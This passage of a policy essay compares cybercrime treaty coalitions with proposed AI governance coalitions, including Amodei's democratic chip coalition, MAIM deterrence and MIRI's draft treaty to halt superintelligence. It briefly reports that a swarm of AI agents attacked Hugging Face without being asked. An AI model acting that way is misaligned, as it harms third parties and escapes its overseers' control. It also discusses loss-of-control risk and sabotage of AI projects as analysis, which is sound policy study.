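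| Candidate | What it can check | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud companies | Who rents computing power, and how much | Developers with their own data centres |
| Chip sellers | The first buyer | Resale, smuggling and remote use |
| Developers that offer models online | Customers' accounts and some of their activity | Open-weight models running elsewhere |

Cloud companies are the closest equivalent to banks. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) treats them as intermediaries for AI regulation, and *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) proposes that they check their customers as banks do. The American export rule of November 2026 already gives chip exporters a reason to ask whom a foreign data centre serves. But as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out, a developer that runs its own machines has no intermediary.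 The largest developers, which pose the greatest risk, are the most able to buy their own machines.

Model developers would need better customer records to do this job, as the June 2026 order to Anthropic showed. They would also need a reason to do it well. A bank that leaves Nauru gives up very little, but a cloud company that refuses customers from a large economy loses a major market to its competitors. Some of those competitors are Chinese, and an excluded state could rent computing power from them more easily than it could replace the dollar.

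## Two rival cybercrime treaties

None of the states on FATF's lists founded a rival body, but Russia, which objected to the Budapest Convention on computer crime, sought a rival treaty. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation that now has 46 member states, opened the convention for signature in 2001. Russia never signed it, and in 2019 won a vote in the UN General Assembly to start work on a second treaty, which governments began signing in Hanoi in October 2025. But the new treaty takes most of its core from the old one, and nearly half of the states that voted against starting work on it have now signed it.

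### What the Budapest Convention requires

Members must criminalize nine kinds of conduct. *Jurisdictional Creep* (Scher-Zagier, 2025) classes seven of them as crimes that depend on computers, such as breaking into a system or intercepting data. The other two are commercial-scale copyright infringement and offences involving child sexual abuse material. Members must also give their police the power to preserve and collect electronic evidence, and must help each other's investigators. The help has to be quick because companies may delete server logs within days. Hindustan Times' *Brics backed UN cybercrime treaty at Delhi summit* cites a 2013 estimate that ordinary foreign requests for data held in the United States took about ten months.

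Members of the Council of Europe can sign and ratify the Budapest Convention, but most other states need an invitation. The Council of Europe's *The Convention on Cybercrime (Budapest Convention, ETS No. 185) and its Protocols* explains that an applicant first needs a law, or at least a draft, indicating that it is likely to apply the convention. If the current parties agree, the Council invites it to join. Invitations last five years, and those to Burkina Faso and Niger expired unused. Admission therefore depends on a state's conduct, but the current parties can also keep out a state they distrust.

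States outside the convention lose less than they would under a chip embargo. They miss the fast channels for requests and a vote on later rules, but they can still copy the convention's provisions. About 85 percent of states have drawn on it when writing their own laws, according to CADE's *Council of Europe report shows near-global adoption of cybercrime laws*.

Article 32(b) caused the most trouble. It lets police in one member state obtain data stored in another without asking that state's government, if someone with the legal authority to disclose the data agrees. French police could, for example, read a suspect's email on a Spanish server if the suspect freely consented. Governments that dislike the article worry that a company might consent in the suspect's place without the government ever finding out. A state that joins the convention cannot opt out of this article.

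### Why Russia, India and Brazil stayed out

Russia could have joined the convention. It belonged to the Council of Europe until March 2022 and helped to draft the treaty, but Meduza's *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against 'extremism'* describes it as the only council member that never signed. Russian officials said that Article 32 threatened national sovereignty. The Jakarta Post's *How the world can counter use of ICTs for criminal purposes* (2023), an opinion article that takes Russia's side, calls the convention an American means of controlling its members.

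Alexander Seger, who ran the Council of Europe's work on the convention until 2025, disputes this in Just Security. He points out that G8 ministers meeting in Moscow in 1999 had agreed to the provision on cross-border access. In his view, Russia stayed out because it wanted governments to control what information reached their citizens, and most Budapest members did not. Seger is defending his own institution, but the timing gives his account some support. Vladimir Putin approved an information security doctrine aimed at such control in September 2000, a year before the convention opened for signature.

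Russia originally stayed out of the Budapest Convention because it rejected the terms, but now it almost certainly couldn't join. The Council of Europe expelled it after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, so it would probably need an invitation, which Ukraine, as a party, could block.

India took no part in drafting the Budapest Convention and could join only by invitation. For two decades it refused to accede, because Article 32(b) would have allowed foreign authorities to reach data on Indian servers without India's permission. Its officials also objected to accepting rules that other states had written.

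Brazil had made the same complaint about who wrote the rules, but the Council of Europe invited it to join the treaty in December 2019, and Brazil joined in November 2022. It apparently decided that quicker access to foreign evidence mattered more than having missed the drafting. Large enough benefits can overcome this kind of objection. Russia objected to the treaty's purpose, so better terms would probably not have changed its mind.

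### How Russia got a majority

Russia pressed for a UN treaty at a crime congress in 2010 and got a group of experts instead. The group met seven times between 2011 and 2021 without agreeing that a treaty was needed. It worked in Vienna, where states decide such matters by consensus, so members of the Budapest Convention could block any proposal. *Sovereign or Global Internet?* describes Russia's efforts to move the discussion to New York, where the General Assembly decides by majority and each state has one vote.

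On 27 December 2019 the UN General Assembly adopted a Russian resolution setting up a committee to draft a treaty. It passed by 79 votes to 60, with 33 abstentions (UN General Assembly, *Countering the use of information and communications technologies for criminal purposes*, 2019). China and India voted for it, Brazil abstained, and the United States and every EU member voted against. At least five parties to the Budapest Convention, including Serbia and Sri Lanka, voted in favour.

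The resolution's co-sponsors included North Korea, Iran and Belarus, as The Cipher Brief's *The UN Cybercrime Convention Is Digital Solidarity's First Real Test* notes, but a majority needed many states with no particular interest in censorship. An article in Lawfare suggests that these states might have agreed because a UN treaty offered them a part in writing the rules and some prospect of help. Many developing countries feel they gain too little from the internet economy, and they suffer from cybercrime they can't afford to fight.

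Morse and Keohane would call this competitive regime creation. Russia did not have to raise money for a new organisation or persuade each supporter to join one, because nearly every state already had a seat in the Assembly.

### Why the majority could not write the treaty

Winning the 2019 vote let Russia's side start the negotiations but not control them. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts Resolution Outlining Terms for Negotiating Cybercrime Treaty* reports that in May 2021 the Assembly approved three amendments to the terms, then adopted the amended terms unanimously. Under the final terms, if the committee could not reach consensus on a substantive matter, a decision would require a two-thirds majority of the states voting.

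Russia was well short of a two-thirds majority. In 2019, 79 states voted in favour and 60 against, which gave it about 57 percent of the votes. With the same number voting, it would have needed 93 votes, and 47 would have been enough to block it. To add an offence against the wishes of the Budapest members, Russia had to win over many of the states that had abstained and keep supporters who wanted help against fraud but had no interest in punishing dissent.

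Most Budapest members had opposed the project but took part in the talks. If they had boycotted them, Russia's side might have had two-thirds of the votes, and the treaty would have gone ahead on worse terms. A majority made up of non-members used what Gruber calls go-it-alone power against the Budapest members, though the term usually describes a small club that goes ahead without outsiders.

The members also had a tested text, whereas Russia's 2021 draft contained offences that many governments could not accept. Scher-Zagier quotes one that would have required every state to punish anyone who used technology to "humiliate" people because of their ethnicity, language or religion. The first negotiating session opened four days after Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and Russia's representative spoke there about sovereignty and non-interference. Seger recalls that most participants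 found this highly cynical.

The committee settled the text in August 2024. In the final session, Iran, with Russian support, called for votes to remove human rights safeguards and lost them. The General Assembly adopted the treaty without a vote on 24 December 2024.

### How much the new treaty copied

The UN Convention against Cybercrime, also called the Hanoi Convention, is close enough to the Budapest Convention that its offences mostly match.

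| | Budapest Convention | UN convention |
|---|---|---|
| Who can join | Council of Europe members, the states that helped draft it, and others by invitation | Any state |
| Offences | Nine kinds | Eight of the same nine, without copyright; adds grooming of children, sharing intimate images without consent, and laundering the proceeds |
| Cross-border access to data with the holder's consent alone | Yes | No |
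| Position in 2026 | 82 parties in July | 96 signatories and 3 ratifications in early December; not in force |

Seger says the provisions on offences, investigative powers and cooperation were all "copied from the Budapest Convention". Russia wanted to avoid the word "cybercrime", but had to accept a very long title that includes both that word and its own phrase.

Russia and India got a UN convention without Article 32(b). Its negotiators also left out the tools in a 2022 protocol to the Budapest Convention, which help police obtain data from companies abroad. A government that wants those tools still has to join the Budapest Convention, so the UN convention isn't a full substitute.

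### The human rights objections

*The 'Hanoi Convention' against cybercrime* (Seger, 2025) says that most democracies had resisted a UN treaty for more than thirty years because they feared for human rights and a free internet. Many rights groups and technology companies object to the final text, above all to its reach. A member can ask others for electronic evidence of any crime that carries a prison sentence of at least four years, and some governments punish criticism that heavily. Critics also fear that states could use the convention's surveillance powers against journalists and security researchers.

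Scher-Zagier points to another problem, which the negotiators paid little attention to. The convention lets a state prosecute a crime committed anywhere if the victim is one of its nationals. He imagines an American journalist who finds an unprotected company database and reports that it exposes Russians' personal data. Russia could treat this as illegal access and ask Turkey to arrest her while she is on holiday in Istanbul.

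Defenders point to the convention's safeguards. Under Article 6, nothing in the convention permits the suppression of human rights. Article 24 requires limits on surveillance, and Article 40 allows a state to refuse help if it believes that a request aims to punish someone for their political opinions. The US government argued in 2024 that the treaty could not stop a state from repressing people at home, but that no state could properly use it for that purpose. The European Commission argued, in a text reproduced by EU Monitor, that the treaty would allow cooperation with many countries that had no agreement with the EU or its members.

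In the treaty's defence, Budapest members can already ask each other for electronic evidence of ordinary crimes. The new treaty changes who can ask. A German court can refuse a Russian request, so the safeguards should protect people in Germany fairly well. They will do little to protect a dissident who flees from one repressive state to another, because neither government wants to refuse the other. Those two governments could have cooperated without a treaty, but the treaty gives them a more respectable way to do it.

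The Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime took the many signatures in Hanoi to mean that the most suspicious Western governments no longer had these concerns. That may be too generous, since a government that still distrusts other parties might sign to keep its influence over how they apply the treaty. The United States did not sign and, according to The Record, was still reviewing the text.

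### Who has signed

Seventy-one states, including Russia, China, Brazil, France and the UK, signed the convention in Hanoi, as did the EU. The Dutch Treaty Database's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime* lists Germany among the states that signed in 2026, and later entries add Canada, the Netherlands and Norway. By the end of September, 28 of the 60 states that had voted against the project in 2019 had signed the convention.

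India signed only on 25 September 2026, although it had voted for the Russian resolution and spent five years negotiating. It hesitated partly because its neighbours Pakistan and China can send it requests for data once it is a party. The Indian government has not said publicly how it would handle such requests.

The UN treaty needs forty ratifications to take effect. In *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse*, Propp (2026) counts three, from Qatar, Azerbaijan and Vietnam, all with reservations. Qatar excluded the articles on child sexual abuse and intimate images, which it said conflicted with Islamic law. Russia had not ratified the treaty, but Meduza reported in August that the Russian government planned to submit it to parliament by the end of the year, also with reservations.

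### Did the Budapest Convention suffer?

The Budapest Convention had 64 parties at the end of 2019 and 82 by June 2026, according to the Council of Europe's *State of signatures, ratifications and accessions to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2026). European governments joined largely because they belonged to the Council of Europe, so the better test of whether the UN project drew states away is whether fewer other states joined after 2019.

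| Period | New parties from outside the Council of Europe | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2002–2013 | 5 | 0.4 |
| 2014–2019 | 15 | 2.5 |
| 2020–2023 | 4 | 1 |
| January 2024 to July 2026 | 13 | About 5 |

Seger thinks Russia's plan backfired because the UN talks drew attention to the Budapest Convention and made more states want to join. The last row seems to support him, but the average since 2019 is about 2.6 new parties a year, hardly different from the six years before. Some states may have put off joining between 2020 and 2023 because of the pandemic or to wait for the UN talks, and then caught up. The Council of Europe also runs projects that help governments write the necessary laws, and it credited this work when it invited Malaysia in 2025. The figures are therefore good evidence that the rival treaty did not weaken the Budapest Convention, but not that it strengthened it.

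Nigeria, Cameroon and Rwanda sided with Russia in 2019 by voting for the UN project, and later joined the Budapest Convention. Papua New Guinea signed the UN treaty in 2025 and joined the Budapest Convention the following May. Kazakhstan, which belongs to both Pax Silica and WAICO, has signed the UN treaty and has been invited to join the Budapest Convention. Most of these governments treat both treaties as sources of help rather than as opposing camps.

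This could change once the UN treaty is in force. A government that has joined neither treaty might then decide that one is enough and choose the UN treaty, which it can join without an invitation.

### The next round

Russia has another chance to get what it wanted, because when the General Assembly adopted the convention, it also agreed to negotiate a protocol that could add more crimes. Anjum and Abdalla (2026), in *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?*, describe a Russian draft that covers extremism, public disorder and some statements about history. China's proposals include making it a crime to intentionally spread false information with AI. The EU, the UK, Norway and New Zealand want proof that existing law leaves a gap before anyone adds an offence.

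In January 2026, states also failed to agree on rules for the treaty's future meetings, mainly because they disagreed about how far to admit campaign groups and other outside experts. Negotiators are due to meet again on the protocol in January 2027. Even if they agree on a text, states can't consider adopting it until the convention has sixty parties, so new offences are probably years away.

Outsiders could use the General Assembly against an AI coalition in the same way. If thirty states wrote rules for testing advanced models, they would hold at most thirty of the Assembly's 193 votes, and the other states could start work on a rival set. The Assembly has already approved a scientific panel on AI over an American objection. Once work on a rival set began, the coalition's members would do better to bring their own text than to stay away, especially if they had already won support from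 governments that cared more about getting help than about the dispute.

A rival treaty is a better substitute for a coalition's rules than for its goods. Any two governments can exchange evidence about a crime, so a UN treaty could offer much of what the Budapest Convention offered. But a UN vote cannot supply the advanced chips that an AI coalition withholds.

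## The proposal for a coalition of democracies

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, wants democracies to form a coalition that withholds advanced chips from their adversaries. He described an early version, which he called an "entente", in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. Democracies would scale up AI quickly, secure their own chip supply and block or delay their adversaries'. Their lead would give them military superiority, and they would share AI's benefits with countries that supported their strategy of promoting democracy. Amodei hoped that even hostile governments would eventually prefer this bargain to competing with a stronger opponent.

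He set out the terms in more detail in June 2026 in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Members would share chips and chipmaking equipment freely, deny both to adversaries and adopt compatible safety rules. They would also defend one another with AI-powered drones and cyberdefences, and reject the use of AI for repression at home. Each would keep full authority over its own affairs. Democracies with similar values would start the coalition and then admit less similar countries willing to meet its standards.

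The safety rules would go well beyond what Pax Silica asks of its members. Independent evaluators would test the most powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. Governments could block a model that failed.

Amodei thinks a lead matters so much because AI could soon do the work of millions of brilliant people. He compares a country three years behind in AI to an army of medieval swordsmen facing marines from the Second World War.

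### How the plan changed

In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers should improve their models more slowly, because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July without being asked. He proposed that each company give outside evaluators the same kind of access as its employees, that democracies agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and that they then try to coordinate with authoritarian governments.

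Amodei did not relax the terms for China. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that he also asked Washington to stop chip smuggling and prevent Chinese companies from renting foreign data centres. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* described the international part of the plan as working with China on safety while keeping the export controls.

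| Date | Pace of AI development | Rival states |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Scale up quickly to gain a clear advantage | Isolate the worst adversaries until they accept the coalition's bargain |
| June 2026 | Test powerful models and block those that are too dangerous | Deny them chips, and admit those that come to meet the standards |
| September 2026 | Slow down, but keep a lead | Deny them chips, but try to agree on safety and pace |
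| November 2026 | Pass laws that include limits on how fast AI can improve itself | Coordinate with China on safety and keep export controls |

An excluded state could therefore now cooperate on safety without joining the coalition.

### The argument in four premises

Amodei doesn't present his case as a formal argument, but the plan depends on four premises:

1. Democracies can gain a lead in AI and keep it.
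2. Outsiders will come to prefer joining.
3. States that cannot or will not join will neither attack the coalition's projects nor develop AI more recklessly.
4. Members will use their lead to make AI safer.

The plan could still work after some failures. Amodei says that even if some states never join, the coalition would leave democracies in the strongest position to contain them. A war over data centres would be much harder to recover from, and so would a race in which both sides stopped testing their models properly.

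### Can democracies keep a lead?

Democracies have a large advantage in hardware. The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington* describes an analysis, cited by Anthropic, which projects that the Chinese company Huawei will supply 4 percent as much computing power as the American chip designer Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the US Senate for Anthropic, called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the most important factor that governments could control in the competition with China.

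Chinese models are much closer to the frontier than one would expect from these figures. Anthropic blames chip smuggling, the renting of chips abroad and unauthorised distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. In September 2026, three American security agencies made a similar accusation about distillation. China's commerce ministry called the accusation groundless and said that many AI companies used the technique, according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026).

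If Anthropic is right, stricter enforcement would widen the gap. The effect would be smaller if Chinese developers have also become better at building good models with little computing power. Both are probably partly true, and nobody outside the Chinese companies can easily tell how much each contributes.

Enforcement also carries risks for the United States. In NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution points out that China can restrict rare earths and that American data centres use many Chinese components. Washington has even been willing to sell China Nvidia's fairly advanced H200 chips, but Beijing has avoided them to develop its own industry. So China's drive for self-sufficiency could continue even if Washington loosened the controls.

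Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks what a lead in AI would consist of. One country could have the best models while another put AI into more factories, vehicles and hospitals. A better model can help design a drone, but somebody still has to find the minerals and manufacture it. On this evidence, the coalition could probably keep a lead in computing power for some years, but it is much less certain that this would give it the military superiority Amodei expects.

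### Would outsiders rather join?

Amodei wants to keep increasing the benefits of joining and the disadvantages of staying out. This could work for a state that can pass the test and has no good substitute for the members' chips, the situation Gruber's theory describes. But some states can bargain without joining either side. NDTV reports that when Huawei bid to build AI data centres for the Egyptian government, the US government rushed to make a counter-offer.

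China would find it much harder to join. Members would have to reject AI-powered repression and adopt safeguards against it. Amodei suggests safeguards such as limits on mass surveillance and a ban on using fully autonomous weapons at home. China's Communist Party relies on surveillance and censorship to stay in power, so its leaders would probably see these conditions as a threat to their rule, even if they agreed with every safety rule. In practice, the political conditions therefore exclude the country whose cooperation on safety matters most.

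Amodei replies that membership would widen in steps and ideally include the whole world. This is a good answer for Karsia, the invented monarchy, which might accept limits on surveillance in return for chips, but a weaker one for China. Amodei doesn't say who would judge whether a state had met the standards, or how soon it would get its chips. He also expects some regimes to remain outside and wants the coalition to "contain and outcompete" them, so a government that thinks it is one of them has little reason to begin reforms.

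The coalition could instead use two tests. A state that accepted inspections of its AI developers could take part in a safety agreement, whatever its political system, while full membership and unrestricted access to chips would still require safeguards against repression. Amodei's later essays come closer to this by separating talks with China from the coalition of democracies. They propose safety cooperation with China but give it no route to more chips.

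### When allies lose access too

Members would also have to trust one another to keep sharing. In June 2026, a day after Amodei published his proposal, the US Commerce Department issued an order that led Anthropic to switch off its two newest models for everyone. The order covered even foreigners inside the United States, including some of Anthropic's own staff, according to Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026). Foreign users regained access to the more widely used model after about eighteen days.

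The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* says the government cited undefined national security concerns. By Anthropic's account, officials were worried about a narrow jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards. The company replied that other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had the same capability. Even if officials had a good safety reason, allies had no part in the decision.

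The cut-off did not drive American partners away, at least in public. Thirteen days after the order, 35 countries signed the AI opportunity statement at the second Pax Silica summit. They had probably planned to attend before they lost access, and signing committed them to little. States that depend on a supplier may also avoid quarrelling with it in public while they look for an alternative.

Some foreign customers have reportedly moved to Chinese models, but the suspension is only one possible cause. Chinese models are often cheaper than American ones, and KPBS notes that by some measures they are just as capable. NDTV describes low prices as a threat to Anthropic's and OpenAI's market share without mentioning the suspension.

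Customers looking for lower prices would have started switching before June and continued after access returned. Those who feared another cut-off would pay more or accept worse performance to run a model on their own computers, and that model need not be Chinese. Price seems the better explanation for a general shift among businesses. The suspension better explains why governments want a backup, the motive Woodward and Rogoyski describe in their study of AI sovereignty.

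To keep its members, a coalition would therefore need rules for its leader as well as for outsiders. Washington could promise allied governments advance notice of an emergency order, or exempt their hospitals and cyber-security agencies from it. Without such a promise, allies would do better to ask for chips than for access to American models, because a foreign government would find it harder to switch off data centres in their own countries.

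### How Chinese commentators read the plan

In the Fudan University commentary, Yao Xu and Guo Borui interpret the June essay largely as corporate strategy. They think strict testing rules would favour a company like Anthropic that already tests its models heavily, and would reassure investors before it sold shares to the public. They also think Amodei stressed democratic values and chip controls partly to repair Anthropic's relations with the Trump administration. In their view, the June order shows that a company that ties itself to national strategy can lose its foreign customers overnight.

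This warning is reasonable because Anthropic has a commercial interest in limiting Chinese competition. Yao and Guo are less convincing when they say testing would burden start-ups and universities. According to *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, an article in The Decoder, Anthropic's proposed rules would apply only to developers that train very large models and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion on AI research.

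The commentators also object that Amodei would ban fully autonomous weapons only inside the United States. His reason is that countries such as Ukraine may need them against an invader, and he wants courts or other overseers to be able to restrain the weapons wherever armies use them. The commentators are still right that his plan would protect Americans more than foreigners.

The commentary says little about any danger to China. Official reactions to the September essay were harsher. The state-run newspaper Global Times called it a "Cold War playbook" for containing China, and foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that fearmongering and confrontation would disrupt global AI governance. Outside China, The Decoder had already compared the June essay to Cold War thinking. Like Beijing's protest about the San Francisco Declaration, the Chinese complaints are only weak evidence of fear.

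### Would excluded states race more recklessly?

Max Tegmark, a physicist who studies AI safety at MIT, argues in *The Hopium Wars* (2024) that the entente would start a "suicide race". The winner of an ordinary arms race ends up better off than the loser, but Tegmark thinks both sides would lose a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as AI that can do essentially all cognitive tasks at least as well as people. He argues that researchers are closer to building AGI than to controlling it, so the first country to build it would probably lose control of it. He also expects that if democracies scale up quickly, China will too, and both will neglect safety to win.

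If Tegmark is right, the Prisoner's Dilemma is the wrong model for the race, because a state that raced while its rival was cautious would destroy them both. Each government would have a selfish reason to hold back, whatever the other did. Tegmark therefore wants countries to set binding safety standards for their own developers, encourage AI tools that people can control, and delay AGI until its developers can show that it is safe. The United States and China could then coordinate their rules.

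The disagreement depends partly on how one weighs the risk of losing control of AI against the risk of permanent tyranny. Suppose, with invented numbers, that without a race there is a 30 percent chance of permanent tyranny and a 10 percent chance that people lose control of AI, that only one of these can happen, and that both are equally bad. If racing cut the risk of tyranny to 15 percent and raised the risk of losing control to 20 percent, the total risk would fall from 40 to 35 percent. If racing instead raised the risk of losing control to 30 percent, the total would rise to 45 percent. Amodei and Tegmark could agree about China and still disagree about the race, because Amodei is more confident that developers can keep AI under control.

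Tegmark was criticising the 2024 plan. Amodei has since dropped the demand to scale up quickly, but he still wants the democracies' lead to be "as large as possible". *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* criticises him for ignoring the security dilemma, and the June essay indeed doesn't consider how an adversary might respond to the coalition's military preparations.

There is little evidence so far that exclusion has made Chinese developers more reckless. It has given Beijing another reason to build its own chips, but China can do that and still test its models. Several Chinese companies signed safety commitments after the chip controls began. However, a full coalition would put them under more pressure, and the evidence may miss skipped tests because governments seldom disclose them.

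Amodei expects Chinese projects to run risks that American companies are carefully preventing. His account of the OpenAI agents weakens this contrast, since he says similar but less severe incidents happened elsewhere in the industry, including at Anthropic.

### Would a rival attack first?

A rival that doubts it can catch up might try to stop the leader instead. Bauschard cites a March 2025 report by FP Analytics, the research arm of *Foreign Policy* magazine. FP Analytics warned that if Chinese leaders thought American companies were close to AGI, they might move against Taiwan, attack American interests or disrupt the AI projects before the advantage became permanent. A large lead could therefore put the leader in more danger, because the rival would think it was running out of time to act.

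Suppose a rival believes that, if it does nothing, the coalition has a chance p of gaining a decisive advantage, which would cost the rival L. An attack would prevent this with probability s, at a cost C in retaliation and lost trade. Attacking looks worthwhile if

s × p × L > C.

If s is 0.4, p is 0.5, L is 100 and C is 30, the expected benefit of attacking is 20, which is less than C, so the rival waits. If the members' boasts raise p to 0.9, the benefit rises to 36 and the rival attacks. If the members also offer credible guarantees that reduce the rival's loss from 100 to 60, the benefit falls to about 22 and the rival waits again. Amodei's offer to share AI's benefits could have this effect, but only if the excluded government expected to survive after accepting it.

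C would be very large in reality, because the United States has nuclear weapons and China depends on foreign trade. But chip controls may reduce C slightly. If China cannot buy the best chips made in Taiwan, it has less to lose from a war that stops the factories that make them.

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang made the threat of attack part of a plan for stability in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They argue that the great powers already face a situation they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which a state that tries to dominate others through AI can expect them to sabotage its project. Rivals could begin with spying and covert tampering, then attack data centres or their power supplies with malware, and finally bomb them. Fear of sabotage should discourage each side from trying to dominate the others. The plan would make deterrence safer by placing data centres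 away from cities and making clear which actions would provoke which response.

The name MAIM recalls mutual assured destruction, the idea that nuclear powers won't attack each other because both would be destroyed. RAND researchers Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr doubted the comparison in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025). A nuclear power's threat to retaliate after an attack is easy to believe. Under MAIM, a state would have to strike first, perhaps against a nuclear power, to stop research that had not yet hurt anyone. It might not know how close the research was to success, and the damage might be temporary if the project could move to other computers.

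Hendrycks and Adam Khoja answered such criticisms in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025). They suggest watching for a more specific danger, AI systems that carry out AI research with almost no human involvement. A large project of this kind would need a lot of computing power and would be hard to hide from spies. Deterrence also doesn't require certainty, since a government may hold back if it thinks sabotage is likely. They argue that the alternatives, such as racing for a monopoly or relying on an unverifiable treaty, are worse.

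The RAND researchers seem right that the threat of sabotage would be a much less reliable deterrent than nuclear retaliation. But a frightened government might still try to sabotage Amodei's coalition, even if the attempt was likely to fail. If Hendrycks and his colleagues are right instead, openly seeking superiority would invite the attacks that are supposed to deter it. Either way, the coalition would be safer if rivals could see that its developers were keeping to limits. Embedded evaluators could help, but Beijing would hardly trust an American team to report on American companies.

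### Would members spend their lead on safety?

Amodei accepts that democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead. Suppose the coalition leads by 12 months and slows to half speed while its rival continues at full speed. After 24 months, the coalition will have made 12 months' worth of progress, a delay of 12 months, and the rival will have caught up. If the coalition instead slowed to three-quarters speed, the rival would take 48 months to catch up, but the total delay would still be 12 months.

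Amodei thinks an extra year or two for safety research could greatly reduce the danger. If Chinese developers are only a few months behind, a slowdown by democracies alone would not provide that much time, although it would help that followers who depend on copying the leaders would slow down too. An agreement with China could provide far more time, because the democracies would no longer have to use up their lead to get it. Coordination with China is therefore central to the plan, even though Amodei lists it last and considers it difficult.

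It is also unclear whether members would choose to slow down. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he agreed on the need to pace development, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. In November, Amodei proposed laws that would require testing and limit how fast AI could improve itself. But companies can abandon voluntary promises when a competitor gets ahead, and some of the coordination Amodei wants would be legal only with the government's help.

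President Trump may not provide that help. He described efforts to make his administration slow AI development as part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China get ahead. Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*, quotes him as saying "whoever wins AI wins". A government that believes this would use a lead to get further ahead.

The coalition's other aims would also compete with safety for use of its lead. Members would want AI for drones, intelligence and weapons research, and their generals would object to losing an advantage while evaluators ran more tests. The Council on Foreign Relations mentions reports that Anthropic placed engineers with the US National Security Agency to work on offensive cyber operations. Such work may help defend democracies, but it makes it harder for China to believe that the coalition is motivated by safety.

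### Verification and legitimacy

Ryan (2026), in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, argues that a closed group is a poor way to manage dangers that cross borders. A disease designed with AI would threaten both members and outsiders. To prevent it, inspectors would need to see what developers were doing wherever the danger was, including in countries the members distrusted. Ryan adds that governments are more likely to obey rules they helped to write, and that developing countries appear in the June essay only as recipients of benefits.

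He would start a process in the UN General Assembly to design inspections, and give the states most exposed to biological and cyber risks a central role in setting standards. An organisation broader than any one coalition would then certify the most dangerous systems and restrict them where necessary.

Ryan raises a serious objection to his own plan. In 2001, after about a decade of work, the United States rejected a draft system for verifying the ban on biological weapons, and the negotiations collapsed. He concludes that work on designing AI inspections should start early, but the collapse is also a reason to doubt that a broad process would produce them in time, since the United States or China could refuse to let inspectors in no matter how many other states approved.

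A coalition of democracies could develop inspection methods sooner by trying them on its own members. The cybercrime treaties suggest that rules written by a small group can later form the basis of a wider agreement. But the members of the Budapest Convention offered other states rules they could copy, along with help in applying them. If Amodei's coalition kept its inspection methods secret, or used them mainly to justify withholding chips, outsiders would have much less reason to adopt them.

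## Proposed coalitions to halt superintelligence

Amodei wants democracies to slow AI down while staying ahead. Other proposals would stop everyone, including the coalition's own members, from building superintelligence. States that refuse to join are a greater threat to this kind of coalition than to Amodei's, because a halt fails if any state builds superintelligence, while a coalition that wants a lead can tolerate a few non-members that fall behind.

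The main proposals differ on which states should act first. One would have the United States and China stop developing superintelligence together and then bring in the rest of the world. Others would have middle powers form a coalition and press the two superpowers to stop.

### A treaty between the two leaders

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group, thinks that superintelligence built with today's methods would lead to human extinction. In November 2025 its governance team was promoting a full draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The draft defines superintelligence as any AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can tell beforehand which project would produce such a system, so the limits depend on how many operations a developer uses to train a model:

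- Above 10²⁴ operations, members would ban training. DeepSeek used about three times as many for its V3 model.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴, American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the training in writing.
- Below 10²², developers would need no permission.

People could keep using existing models, but inspectors would have to check that nobody was using the same chips to train new ones. Members would have 120 days to move every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips into declared data centres. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. They would need about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴, so a small hidden cluster could not easily break the main limit. Inspectors could watch the declared data centres with cameras, measure their power use and rerun some of the work to see whether the results matched. If they still couldn't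 tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off.

The draft also restricts research, because better algorithms reduce the computing power needed for a given level of ability by about two-thirds each year. Members would ban work that made general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. Inspectors would interview researchers, and members would offer asylum to whistleblowers.

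An executive council, at first just the United States and China, would run the treaty. It would act only by consensus, and each government could veto the decisions of the technical body that manages inspections. Other members could suggest amendments, which the council could ignore.

The veto weakens inspections. A member that suspects a secret project can request a challenge inspection, and if the council agrees, the suspected state must open the site within 24 hours. China and the United States could therefore each block inspections on their own territory. The draft partly makes up for this by letting each government use its own spies and satellites and by giving both governments everything the technical body learns. These measures might be enough to find a huge data centre, but probably not a small research team.

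### What outsiders get and what they risk

The treaty would give other states a strong reason to join, because only members could own large numbers of AI chips or the machines that make them. Members would normally refuse to sell either to outsiders. They would also need permission to sell outsiders many of the chips used in ordinary electronics. Outsiders could still rent supervised chips in members' data centres, though the draft would allow that to be banned too.

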